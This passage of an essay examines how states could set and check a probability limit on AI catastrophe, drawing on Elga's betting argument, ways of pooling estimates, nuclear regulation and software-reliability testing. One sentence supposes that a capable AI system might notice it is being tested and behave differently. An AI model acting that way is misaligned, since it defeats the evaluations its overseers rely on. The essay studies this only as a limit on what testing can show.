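| Bet A alone | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B alone | +15 | −10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

Someone offers a person the two bets, one after the other. The person knows this in advance, cares only about money, and will not change their mind about H in between. Refusing both bets gives up a certain gain of 5. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

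Anyone with a single probability p for H satisfies the premise. The expected value of bet A is 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. The expected value of bet B is 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every p falls in at least one of those ranges, so at least one bet is always worth taking.

Now suppose the person's credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Across that range, the expected value of bet A falls from 12.5 to −5, and that of bet B rises from −7.5 to 10. Each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in the set and a negative one at others, so it seems reasonable to treat each as optional. But if each bet is optional, the person may apparently refuse both.

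Elga looks for a rule that would prevent this without giving up on imprecision. One candidate rule is to act on the midpoint of the range, here 0.45. A person following it would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and Elga objects that if the evidence can't support an exact probability, it can't support an exact price either. Under another candidate rule, refusing bet A narrows the person's range to 0.6 and above, which makes bet B attractive. By the same reasoning, choosing to put on a poncho should make people more confident of rain.

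A person could instead plan to accept bet B if they refuse bet A. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When she considers bet B, her possible gains and losses are the same whether or not she refused bet A earlier, so he thinks rationality can't require her to choose differently in the two cases. He makes a similar objection to the idea that each refusal is rational but refusing both is not.

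### Replies, and what each costs

*Unsharp sharpness*, by Sahlin and Weirich, offers one of several defenses of credal sets. It defends the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value. A person who follows this rule and looks ahead will see that if they accept bet A, they will also accept bet B, because adding B raises the minimum from −5 to a certain 5. If they refuse bet A, they will later refuse bet B too and end with nothing. So they accept both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the rule escapes his argument. However, the rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information, which would be alarming in a government that is supposed to be studying a danger.

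Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, since nothing requires anyone to rely on the same member of the set for both. Seamus Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also hold that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. The drawback is that a person may knowingly give up a gain of 5.

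Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the problem goes away if imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness, like the vagueness of "tall". On one natural interpretation, it is vague which exact probability the person has, but every candidate favours at least one of the bets, so refusing both is clearly a mistake. But no single probability fits the common choices in Ellsberg's urn either. Anyone who interprets vagueness this way therefore loses one of the main reasons for using credal sets, which was to show that those choices can be rational.

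One can also keep sets as an account of belief and admit that they don't always settle what to do. People face hard choices between incomparable goods, and as Bradley and Steele point out, Elga's argument, if it worked, would show that no goods are incomparable. That seems right as a defence of imprecise belief, but a government that must decide whether to license a training run still needs a way to choose. Some people take the risk of paralysis seriously. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that links to Elga's paper, sets aside an argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action, because that argument relies on imprecise probabilities.

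The planning reply may work better for governments than Elga allows. Sally loses nothing by dropping her plan, because nobody else is relying on it. A state that has told its treaty partners what it will do at the next stage usually loses something by doing otherwise, so the two situations would differ in something the state cares about.

### The precise Bayesian's answer

A precise Bayesian holds one probability function and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Such a person need not ignore the disagreement among the assessors, and can give each assessor's probability pᵢ a weight wᵢ. Let u(C) be the value of some option if the catastrophe happens and u(not C) its value if it doesn't. The option's expected value is

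Σ wᵢ [ pᵢ(C) u(C) + (1 − pᵢ(C)) u(not C) ] = p\*(C) u(C) + (1 − p\*(C)) u(not C),

where p\*(C) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(C) is the weighted average. The spread of the estimates has dropped out. Someone who puts equal weight on the three assessors should make the same choice as someone who has seen thousands of similar cases end in catastrophe 3.4% of the time.

The two people should still respond differently to new evidence. If the highest estimate turned out to rest on an error, the person relying on the assessors would lower their probability from 3.4% to about 0.05%, while the person with thousands of cases would hardly change theirs. So a precise Bayesian can agree that the evidence is thin and that more research would be valuable, and still use a single number for today's decision. Carr (2019) argues that unclear evidence calls for exact credences combined with uncertainty about what one ought to believe,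 and that this does everything imprecise credences are supposed to do. Precise Bayesians can also ask why someone who finds an exact probability arbitrary should accept a set with exact boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the practical answer that a model of belief should be as complicated as its purpose requires and no more.

Defenders of sets accept the algebra but reject the premise that a rational person must have exact weights to put into it. They say that if the evidence is too thin to choose among three estimates, it is usually too thin to show that one of them deserves a weight of 0.33 rather than 0.2. This dispute stems from a disagreement about completeness, the requirement that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent from being undecided. A government that is indifferent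 between two safety programmes would choose either one as soon as someone offered to add a dollar to that programme's budget, while an undecided government might remain undecided. People who choose by the minimum expected value do rank all their options, but they give up a different axiom, a close relative of Savage's sure-thing principle.

Rejecting exact weights seems reasonable for AI catastrophe, where changing the weight on a single assessor can change the average a hundredfold. But the precise Bayesian is right that the alternatives have drawbacks, and a government acting alone might sensibly choose some weights, test how much its decision depends on them, and proceed.

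### Agreement among states

Elga says his conclusion allows different people to hold different exact probabilities on the same evidence. The three assessors could therefore all be rational, each with an exact probability, and still differ by a factor of 10,000. This is a problem for states that want a common limit, but not for a single government.

His bets work differently when each is offered to a different party. Suppose one state gives H a probability of 0.8 and is offered only bet A, while another gives it 0.1 and is offered only bet B. Each state is right to refuse, given its own probability, but together they miss a certain gain of 5. To get it, they would need a deal in which each accepts its bet and they share the proceeds, and sharper beliefs would not help.

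Choosing weights is harder for states too, because they have to negotiate the weights, whereas a person can choose them privately, and each state knows which weights would bring the average below the limit. Averaging can also give a result that is inconsistent with something everyone agrees on. Suppose two states agree that two safeguards fail independently, but one puts each safeguard's chance of failure at 1/3 and the other at 2/3. With equal weights, the average probability that both fail is 5/18. Independence would require 1/4, because each safeguard's average chance of failure is 1/2.

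When states also disagree about values, averaging their probabilities and values can produce a decision that none of them wants. Suppose a pause in AI development would remove the risk of catastrophe entirely but set each of two states back 2 units. One state gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1 and counts it as a loss of 10. The other gives it a probability of 0.001 and counts it as a loss of 1,000. Both expect to lose 1 unit without the pause, so neither wants it. Averaging gives a probability of 0.0505 and a loss of 505, for an expected loss of about 25.5, which makes the pause look well worth it. In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved that when parties differ in both probabilities and values, no precise compromise, other than adopting one party's own position, respects every preference they share. A treaty that overrode a preference all its parties shared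 would be unlikely to last, even if agreement for conflicting reasons doesn't deserve much respect.

Levi thought that sets of probabilities suit groups because a set can represent their disagreement without resolving it. The group agrees on whatever holds for every probability in the set. The three assessors agree that the probability is no higher than 0.1, and if they also agree that a safeguard would halve it, their governments could adopt the safeguard without settling on a number. The assessors still disagree about whether the limit is met, and a government could still manipulate the result by choosing its assessors. The parties would therefore have to decide who may contribute before they knew anyone's estimate.

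## Comparing an uncertain probability with a limit: average, percentile or upper bound

Once the parties have settled who may contribute, they still have three estimates and one limit, so they need a compliance statistic, the single figure they take from an uncertain estimate and compare with the limit. Until they choose one, the condition P(C happens within T) ≤ B has no definite meaning, because some estimates are above B and others below.

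### One panel, different verdicts

The median of the three estimates is the middle one, 1 in 1,000. The geometric mean is the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together:

(0.00001 × 0.001 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.001.

Both equal the limit, so the parties just comply if either is used. They breach it if the same estimates are summarized by the arithmetic mean, which is about 3.4% (34 times the limit), or by the upper bound, which is 10% (100 times the limit).

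The verdicts also change if one assessor leaves the panel. (With two assessors, the median is the midpoint between them.)

| Compliance statistic | All three assessors | Without the highest | Without the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.001, just passes | 0.0005, passes | 0.05, fails |
| Geometric mean | 0.001, just passes | 0.0001, passes | 0.01, fails |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.034, fails | 0.0005, passes | 0.05, fails |
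| Upper bound | 0.1, fails | 0.001, just passes | 0.1, fails |

Removing the most pessimistic assessor makes every statistic pass and lowers the arithmetic mean by a factor of 67, while removing the most optimistic one makes every statistic fail. On a panel this small, the choice of members can matter more than the choice of statistic. A government could pass off the choice of members as a routine question of qualifications.

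Some statistics are easier to manipulate by adding assessors than others. To bring the arithmetic mean down to the limit, a government would have to add 99 assessors who all say 1 in 100,000. Adding just one would bring the median and the geometric mean below the limit. Adding assessors can't lower the upper bound, so the government would have to get the pessimist removed. But under an upper-bound rule, a rival government could put everyone in breach by getting one assessor admitted whose estimate exceeds the limit.

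A high percentile is a compromise between the average and the upper bound. On a panel of 100, the 90th percentile stays the same however high the top few estimates go, so a few extreme members can't determine the result. On a panel of three, it gives little protection against an extreme member.

Negotiators could also keep the same panel and argue about the weights. If the two assessors with lower estimates share the remaining weight equally, the weighted arithmetic mean meets the limit only when the pessimist's weight is below about 0.5%, which is close to excluding the pessimist but may look less blatant.

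### Linear and geometric pooling

A linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean of several assessors' probabilities, and a geometric pool is a weighted geometric mean of them. The better choice depends on why the assessors disagree.

Suppose that one of the three has the right model of how a catastrophe would come about, and that each is equally likely to be the one. There is then a one in three chance that the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10, which alone adds more than 3 percentage points to the overall probability. The linear pool includes this contribution in full. Suppose instead that all three are estimating the same quantity, and that each is as likely to overestimate it by a factor of 100 as to underestimate it by the same factor. Such errors tend to cancel in a geometric mean, whereas an arithmetic mean gives far more weight to the overestimates.

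Disagreement about AI probably has both sources. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration disagreed about several factors that multiply together, and they also started from different views of how the world changes. When the dispute is about which view is right, the geometric pool is hard to defend, because it gives almost no weight to a substantial chance of a large danger.

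Parties who agree on a geometric pool still have to decide whether to pool probabilities or odds. The geometric mean of the three probabilities of catastrophe is 0.001, and that of the three probabilities of avoiding one is about 0.965, so the two do not add up to 1. The usual remedy is to pool the odds, p/(1 − p), and convert the result back to a probability. This gives 0.001035, which is just above the limit, whereas the geometric mean of the probabilities meets it.

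Pooling odds has the advantage that if every assessor accepts that a new finding multiplies the odds of catastrophe by the same factor, the pooled odds change by that factor too. The linear pool with fixed weights lacks this property, but it handles separate causes better. Suppose one assessor gives misuse a probability of 1 in 100 and loss of control 1 in 10,000, and another gives the reverse. If the two causes exclude each other, both assessors put the total at 0.0101. Geometric pooling of each cause separately gives 0.001 for each, and so a total of 0.002, about a fifth of the assessors' figure. The linear pool gives 0.0101 whether one pools the causes separately or pools the totals. A geometric pool also gives zero if any assessor answers zero, whatever the others think.

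With actual forecasts, the choice may affect how far the risk exceeds the limit more than whether it does. The two groups' final medians in that collaboration were 0.12% and 20% by 2100. Their arithmetic mean is about 10% and their geometric mean about 1.5%. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, these are roughly 14 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000 a decade, both above the limit of 1 in 1,000.

### Mean values in US reactor regulation

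The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose the arithmetic mean for comparing uncertain risk estimates with its safety goals. Its 1986 policy statement set two qualitative goals. People near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity. The statement also set two numerical objectives to go with these goals. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

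NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts that the Commission adopted mean estimates for applying these objectives, but warned that users of a mean still need to understand the uncertainties behind it. A few months earlier, its advisory committee on reactor safety had complained that it could find no proper guidance on using such uncertain figures in decisions. In 1990 the Commission told its staff not to use the numerical objectives as licensing standards or requirements, because the uncertainties were still too large.

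Given that history, Behrens and Özcan's claim that operators must show they meet certain probability figures needs qualifying. The Commission used 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage, and 1 in a million for a large release, as benchmarks for judging whether its regulations were strict enough. An individual plant got its licence by complying with those regulations. A regulator with decades of experience in reactor modelling therefore decided against making a probability limit the legal test, which is a reason for caution about doing so for AI.

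The numbers carry more weight when an operator wants to change an existing plant. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, sorts proposed changes by how much they would raise the mean frequency of core damage:

| Increase per reactor-year | Normal treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The NRC considers the change, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
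| From 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | The NRC would not normally consider it |

Operators must also pass a similar test for large early releases of radioactive material, with figures ten times lower. The NRC calls the lines between the regions "intentionally blurry", and its reviewers examine a proposal more closely the nearer it is to a line. Whatever the numbers are, operators must keep independent layers of protection and adequate engineering margins.

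The guide is stricter where operators may approve some changes themselves. If the result exceeds the limit, they may not treat the guidelines as met, though they can still submit the change to the NRC for review. This stricter rule is probably the better model for a treaty. An approximate limit works when one regulator has the authority to use its discretion, but each state in an AI agreement would be judging its own developers, with no regulator above it.

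### Whether a very uncertain mean is meaningful

NRC staff say in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) that the mean is useful but has no everyday intuitive meaning. Their example is a reactor whose core damage frequency has a lognormal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The analysts are 90% sure that the frequency is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year. The most likely value is 1.4 in a million, the median is 10 in a million, and the mean is 27 in a million. The mean is at the 76th percentile, so the analysts think there is about a one in four chance that the true frequency is higher.

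Siu and colleagues defend the mean on practical grounds. It is precisely defined, easy to compute and easy to compare with a simple criterion. It also reflects some of the uncertainty because it uses the whole distribution, whereas the median doesn't change if the worst values get worse. In formal decision theory, the mean is the right quantity under certain conditions, such as when the decision-maker is a precise Bayesian. While drafting Regulatory Guide 1.174, the staff discussed using two criteria together, such as the mean and the 90th percentile, but settled on the mean alone.

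The case for the mean gets weaker as the range gets wider. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. In the reactor example σ is about 1.4, and the mean is 2.7 times the median. If someone takes the assessors' lowest and highest estimates as the 5th and 95th percentiles, σ doubles to 2.8. The median is still 1 in 1,000, but the mean is now fifty times as large, at about 5%.

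The 5% mean is partly an artefact of the distribution, which puts a little weight on impossible probabilities above 1. More than half of the mean comes from those values, and counting each of them as 1 lowers it to about 2.5%. Two governments could therefore agree on the median and the whole 90% range but still differ by a factor of two on the mean, because of the part of the distribution for which they have the least evidence. Both means would be far over the limit, but for a country closer to it, the same disagreement could determine whether the country meets the limit.

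The mean also works better for a limit covering several dangers because, as the NRC points out, an analyst can correctly add the means for independent hazards. Medians do not add in this way. Suppose the probability of each of two separate hazards is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. Each median is 1 in 1,000, so the medians add up to 2 in 1,000. But if the uncertainties are independent, there is a 5 in 9 chance that at least one of the probabilities is 1 in 10, so the median of the total is about 1 in 10. Parties that used medians could therefore judge each hazard acceptable on its own when the total was far over the limit.

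### The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

A rule for a nuclear waste repository comes closer to a binding probability limit than the reactor safety goals do. The US Department of Energy runs the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether it complies. The rule covers the 10,000 years after closure and limits how much radioactive material may escape. If R is the total release, in units where 1 is the release limit, the rule requires

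P(R > 1) < 0.1 and P(R > 10) < 0.001.

The chance of exceeding the limit over the whole period must be less than 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times the limit must be less than 1 in 1,000.

Nobody can observe these probabilities, so the rule also specifies how to estimate them. The Department of Energy's *Results of Performance Assessments* (2014) explains the method. The Department documents a probability distribution for each uncertain property of the repository, such as how readily the waste dissolves. A computer draws one value for each property (56 in the 2009 calculations) and simulates 10,000 possible futures, including some in which people disturb the site. Plotting the proportion of futures in which the release exceeds each level gives one curve. The computer then draws new values and repeats the process until it has 300 curves. Each curve shows how releases could vary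 by chance, and the spread between curves reflects ignorance about the repository.

The number 300 comes from the rule's requirement of at least a 95% probability that the highest computed curve exceeds the 99th percentile of all the curves the method could produce. With 300 random draws, that probability is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95.1%.

The Department has to display the full range of curves, but their mean decides compliance. The rule requires 95% statistical confidence that the mean meets both conditions. To show this, the Department runs the 300 curves as three sets of 100, finds the mean curve of each set, and computes

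m ± t × s/√3,

where m is the average of the three means, s is their standard deviation, and t is a constant from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small number of sets.

In 2014, the release on the mean curve at a probability of 1 in 10 was 0.037, with an upper confidence limit of 0.038, against a limit of 1. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, it was 0.26, with an upper confidence limit of 0.38, against a limit of 10. The repository met both conditions by a factor of more than 25, even at the upper confidence limit.

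The choice of statistic mattered in an earlier calculation, the one redone for the 2009 application. One of its 300 curves broke the limit at the 1 in 10 level. The model had overestimated some releases because it didn't cap the amount of brine that could carry waste to the surface. The EPA examined the curve and found that it didn't affect compliance, because compliance depends on the mean. If the rule had used the highest curve, the repository would have failed until someone found the error.

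That curve still affected the mean, because a curve with a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding the limit adds at least 0.1/300, or 1 in 3,000, to the average probability of exceeding it. In the same calculation, the mean release at the 1 in 1,000 level was 1.1, above the 90th percentile of 1.0. Even among 300 curves, a few high ones can pull the mean above most of the others. On the panel of three assessors, one high estimate has a hundred times as much weight as one of those curves.

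The Department of Energy has to apply for recertification every five years, and it submitted applications in 2004, 2009 and 2014. The EPA found inconsistent input values in the original application, made the Department run a new test, and based its 1998 certification on that test. Reviewers of the 2004 application found that the computer had reused some inputs that it should have drawn afresh and had left out part of one calculation, and the EPA required a corrected run. In this case, at least, one body can check another's estimate of a probability that neither can observe, although both belong to the same government and the rule gives the EPA the final decision.

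### Confidence in the sampling and confidence in the model

The 95% confidence in the waste rule concerns sampling. It means that the computer has run enough cases to estimate the mean of the curves this model would produce with these inputs. More runs would narrow the interval even if the model were badly wrong.

The repository's record shows the difference. The 2004 application gave a mean release of 0.51 at the 1 in 1,000 level, with 95% confidence limits of 0.28 and 0.55. After the Department corrected the errors and updated some inputs, the mean was 0.60, outside those limits. The 2009 application gave a mean of 0.72, with limits of 0.48 and 0.92, and the recalculated mean was 1.1, also outside the limits. The release limit was 10, so the repository still passed both times. With similar changes, a repository close to its limit could have gone from passing with 95% confidence to failing.

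*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides the epistemic uncertainty in such models into uncertainty about parameter values, the choice of model, and what the model leaves out. Regulatory Guide 1.174 accepts the mean as an adequate treatment of parameter uncertainty but says analysts can't handle the other two kinds as formally. The operator must instead show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the result. An alternative counts as reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and it is at least as well founded as the assumption in use.

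In effect, US reactor practice uses a mean within a model and something closer to an upper bound across models. The three assessors disagree mainly about the model. If the pessimist's model is as well founded as the others, the parties could not show that the verdict holds under reasonable alternatives, and they would fail even if they had chosen the median as their statistic. The main dispute would then be whether a model that yields 1 in 10 is broadly accepted.

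Omissions are even harder to account for. The NRC says it is difficult, if not impossible, to determine the size of a contribution that nobody has analysed, such as the influence of an organisation's own performance. After the 2011 reactor accidents at Fukushima, critics made the related complaint that modelled accident frequencies were much lower than a simple count of past accidents suggested. Siu and colleagues reply that such a count treats all plants as identical and ignores the improvements made after earlier accidents. The objection is reasonable, but the two sides had a record of accidents to argue over, which the parties to an AI treaty would lack.

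Large surveys can cause the same confusion between the two kinds of confidence. If the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for their mean answer would extend no more than about two percentage points either side of 18.3%. That would be a fairly precise estimate of researchers' average answer, but it wouldn't show whether that answer is right.

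### Thresholds for AI

Existing AI thresholds mostly do not specify which statistic to compare with the limit. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They may define these by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors, but it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. A clause on acceptance criteria in the second draft of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in December 2024, called for developers to set out the conditions under which they would not proceed because their mitigations could not keep risk below an unacceptable level. Neither text specifies whether the average, a percentile or an upper bound of an uncertain estimate has to be below that level.

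*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a set of proposals from the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that, depending on the statistical approach, a developer could test whether the mean "uplift" is below the threshold or whether the upper end of its confidence interval is. Uplift is how much better people do at a dangerous task with the AI system than with ordinary tools such as an internet search.

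The two tests can give different results. Suppose a trial finds an average uplift of 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 18, and the threshold is 15. The system passes if judged by the mean but fails if judged by the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues say that an interval overlapping the threshold should prompt more work with a larger sample. Four times as many participants would roughly halve the width of the interval, to between 6 and 14 if the average stayed the same, and the system would then pass both tests. This procedure is sensible, but if developers may choose the test after seeing the results, one who finds an interval of 2 to 18 can report the mean instead of running a larger trial.

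The larger sample reduces only sampling uncertainty. It can't show whether the volunteers resemble real attackers, or whether the task in the trial is the step that holds attackers back. Uplift is also not a probability of catastrophe. Raman and colleagues write that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line, and that developers' current frameworks therefore rely on capabilities, an imperfect proxy for risk. A treaty with a probability limit would still need an agreed way to convert an uplift of 10 points into a chance of catastrophe, and that conversion would bring back much of the uncertainty that the proxy avoids.

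Raman and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety, with the threshold set well below the intolerable level. For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a threshold about halfway to a human expert's abilities, because the developer can't withdraw these models after release. They would also leave safeguards out of the calculation for some thresholds, because users can often get around them.

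A margin and a cautious statistic both allow for uncertainty, but they can give different results. Suppose the parties add a margin by lowering the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and compare the median estimate with it. If a panel's estimates run from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,000, the risk fails the test, although no member thinks it exceeds the original limit. If a panel of three gives estimates of 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, the risk just passes, although one member thinks it is a hundred times the original limit. Using the upper bound with the original limit reverses both results. The upper bound also gives governments a reason to fund research that narrows the range, provided that only evidence, not a change of panel, can lower the bound.

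## How an upper bound can be justified from evidence

Evidence supports an upper bound when a higher probability would have made that evidence unlikely, or when a well-tested theory rules the higher probability out. Reviewers can examine such a bound for themselves. People can also assert a bound without this support, as with the three assessors' bound of 1 in 10, which depends on who was on the panel.

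### The rule of three

The simplest evidence is a run of trials without a failure. Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

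p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, bounding a failure probability at 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a bound of 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one failure occurs, the first figure rises to about 4,700.

The 95% means that a system with a failure probability above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The chance that a system which passed is safe also depends on what share of the tested systems were unsafe. Suppose 1 system in 100 never fails and the other 99 each fail, on average, once in 1,000 trials. A system that succeeds in 3,000 trials without a failure then has only about a 17% chance of being the kind that never fails.

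If each trial is a decade of world history, supporting an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the probability of catastrophe per decade takes 3,000 decades without a catastrophe, or 30,000 years. One decade without a catastrophe supports an upper bound of 95%.

### The limits of testing software

Engineers ran into this problem when they began using software to control aircraft. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

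Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers had removed six bugs from a program. Extrapolating from six bugs to 23 isn't very reliable, but even if the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove a total of 23 bugs before the program met the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

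Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that successive fixes improve a program less and less, because frequent faults get fixed early and each later fix removes a rarer one. In one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure once 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times once 130 had. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

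Littlewood and Strigini point out that a rate of one failure in a billion hours gives about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which seems a reasonable requirement. So a limit this strict can be sensible even though no one can show by testing that a system meets it.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 covers everything that AI systems do in a decade, while a test usually covers one task, so the 3,000 tests that an AI company could run very quickly would not be enough. If these systems carry out a billion tasks in the decade, any of which could start a catastrophe, the chance per task has to stay below about 1 in a trillion, and the rule of three requires 3 trillion tests without a failure. Whatever the number of tasks, the tests have to cover about 3,000 times as much activity as the systems carry out in the decade.

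### Why the trials are neither independent nor representative

Copies of one AI model share their flaws, so a thousand copies passing a test are not a thousand independent trials. Suppose 3,000 tests fall into 30 groups of 100, and the tests in each group always pass or fail together. Passing all 3,000 is then only as informative as passing 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to safety systems in which several separately written programs vote on what to do. Such a system is extremely reliable if the programs fail independently, but no feasible experiment could establish that they do at the required level.

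The tests also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could then measure a program's reliability in one environment and use it to predict reliability in another. For an AI catastrophe, the relevant environment gives a system a real opportunity to do enormous harm, which testers can't safely provide. A capable system might also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside a supposedly isolated test, which suggests that making tests more realistic has its own dangers.

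History has similar limits as evidence. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, mention that the lack of recent attacks with biological weapons sets an upper bound on how often they happen. That bound is loose, because ten years without an attack would only support one of about 26% a year. Even that is valid only if conditions stay the same, and the worry is that AI will make such attacks easier.

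### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results, such as how carefully a team designed and checked it. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it as the results come in. But few people can honestly state a whole distribution, and when the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's shape.

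In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend. The method then finds the least favourable result across all priors compatible with those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calls these priors "feasible". They form a credal set, and the least favourable result is the lower probability that the system is safe enough.

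Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. In their example, a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars' rate is no higher. Before any road tests, it is 90% confident that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because they have simple backup systems that engineers can verify. It has no view on how the remaining 10% of its probability is spread over higher fatality rates.

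Write p for the human rate and ε for the company's goal of a hundredth of that. The worst prior puts 90% on exactly ε and 10% just above p, because cars that only narrowly miss the standard are the hardest to catch. After n miles without a death, the company's confidence that its cars meet the standard is

0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this equal to 0.95 gives

n ≈ ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

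The rule of three, which ignores prior beliefs, requires 275 million. If the company had been only 10% confident at the start, it would need 476 million.

No amount of driving can show that the cars are better than ε, because the company stated no belief about rates below it. Changing the car also means more driving is needed. Suppose a company has driven 69 million miles without a death and then brings out a new version. It needs another 19 million miles if it is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, but about 170 million if it is 80% sure, which is more than the first version needed. AI companies replace their models often, so test results for one model may soon be weak evidence about the model in use.

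The method helps less when there is almost nothing to count. Suppose a government is 90% confident that the probability of catastrophe is at most 1 in 100,000 per decade, and has no view on how the remaining 10% is distributed. After a decade without a catastrophe, its worst-case confidence that the limit of 1 in 1,000 is met rises from 90% to about 90.01%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior belief, which the three assessors disagree about. Later work such as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adapts the method to tests that may not be independent, but this can't make up for a shortage of tests.

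### When the argument may be flawed

Where tests run out, experts rely on arguments from theory, and arguments can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

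Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possible flaw.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and papers can have serious flaws without being retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

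For a treaty, suppose an argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and nobody knows anything about the risk if it is. P(X | not A) could then be anything from 0 to 1, so the upper probability is

U(X) = 0.99 × P(X | A) + 0.01 × 1 ≥ 0.01.

Even if the argument proves a catastrophe impossible when it is sound, the upper probability is still 1 in 100, ten times the limit. More precise work within the argument would not lower that probability.

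One could reasonably object that setting P(X | not A) to 1 is absurd, since most bridges with a mistake in their calculations stay up, but someone then has to justify a lower figure. If the parties use the panel's upper bound of 1 in 10 for cases where the argument fails, the possible flaw contributes 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. That uses up the entire limit before they add any risk from the case in which the argument is sound.

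A second argument can help more, provided its flaws are independent of the first one's. If the arguments share an assumption, they could fail together and the benefit could disappear, as with the two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100.

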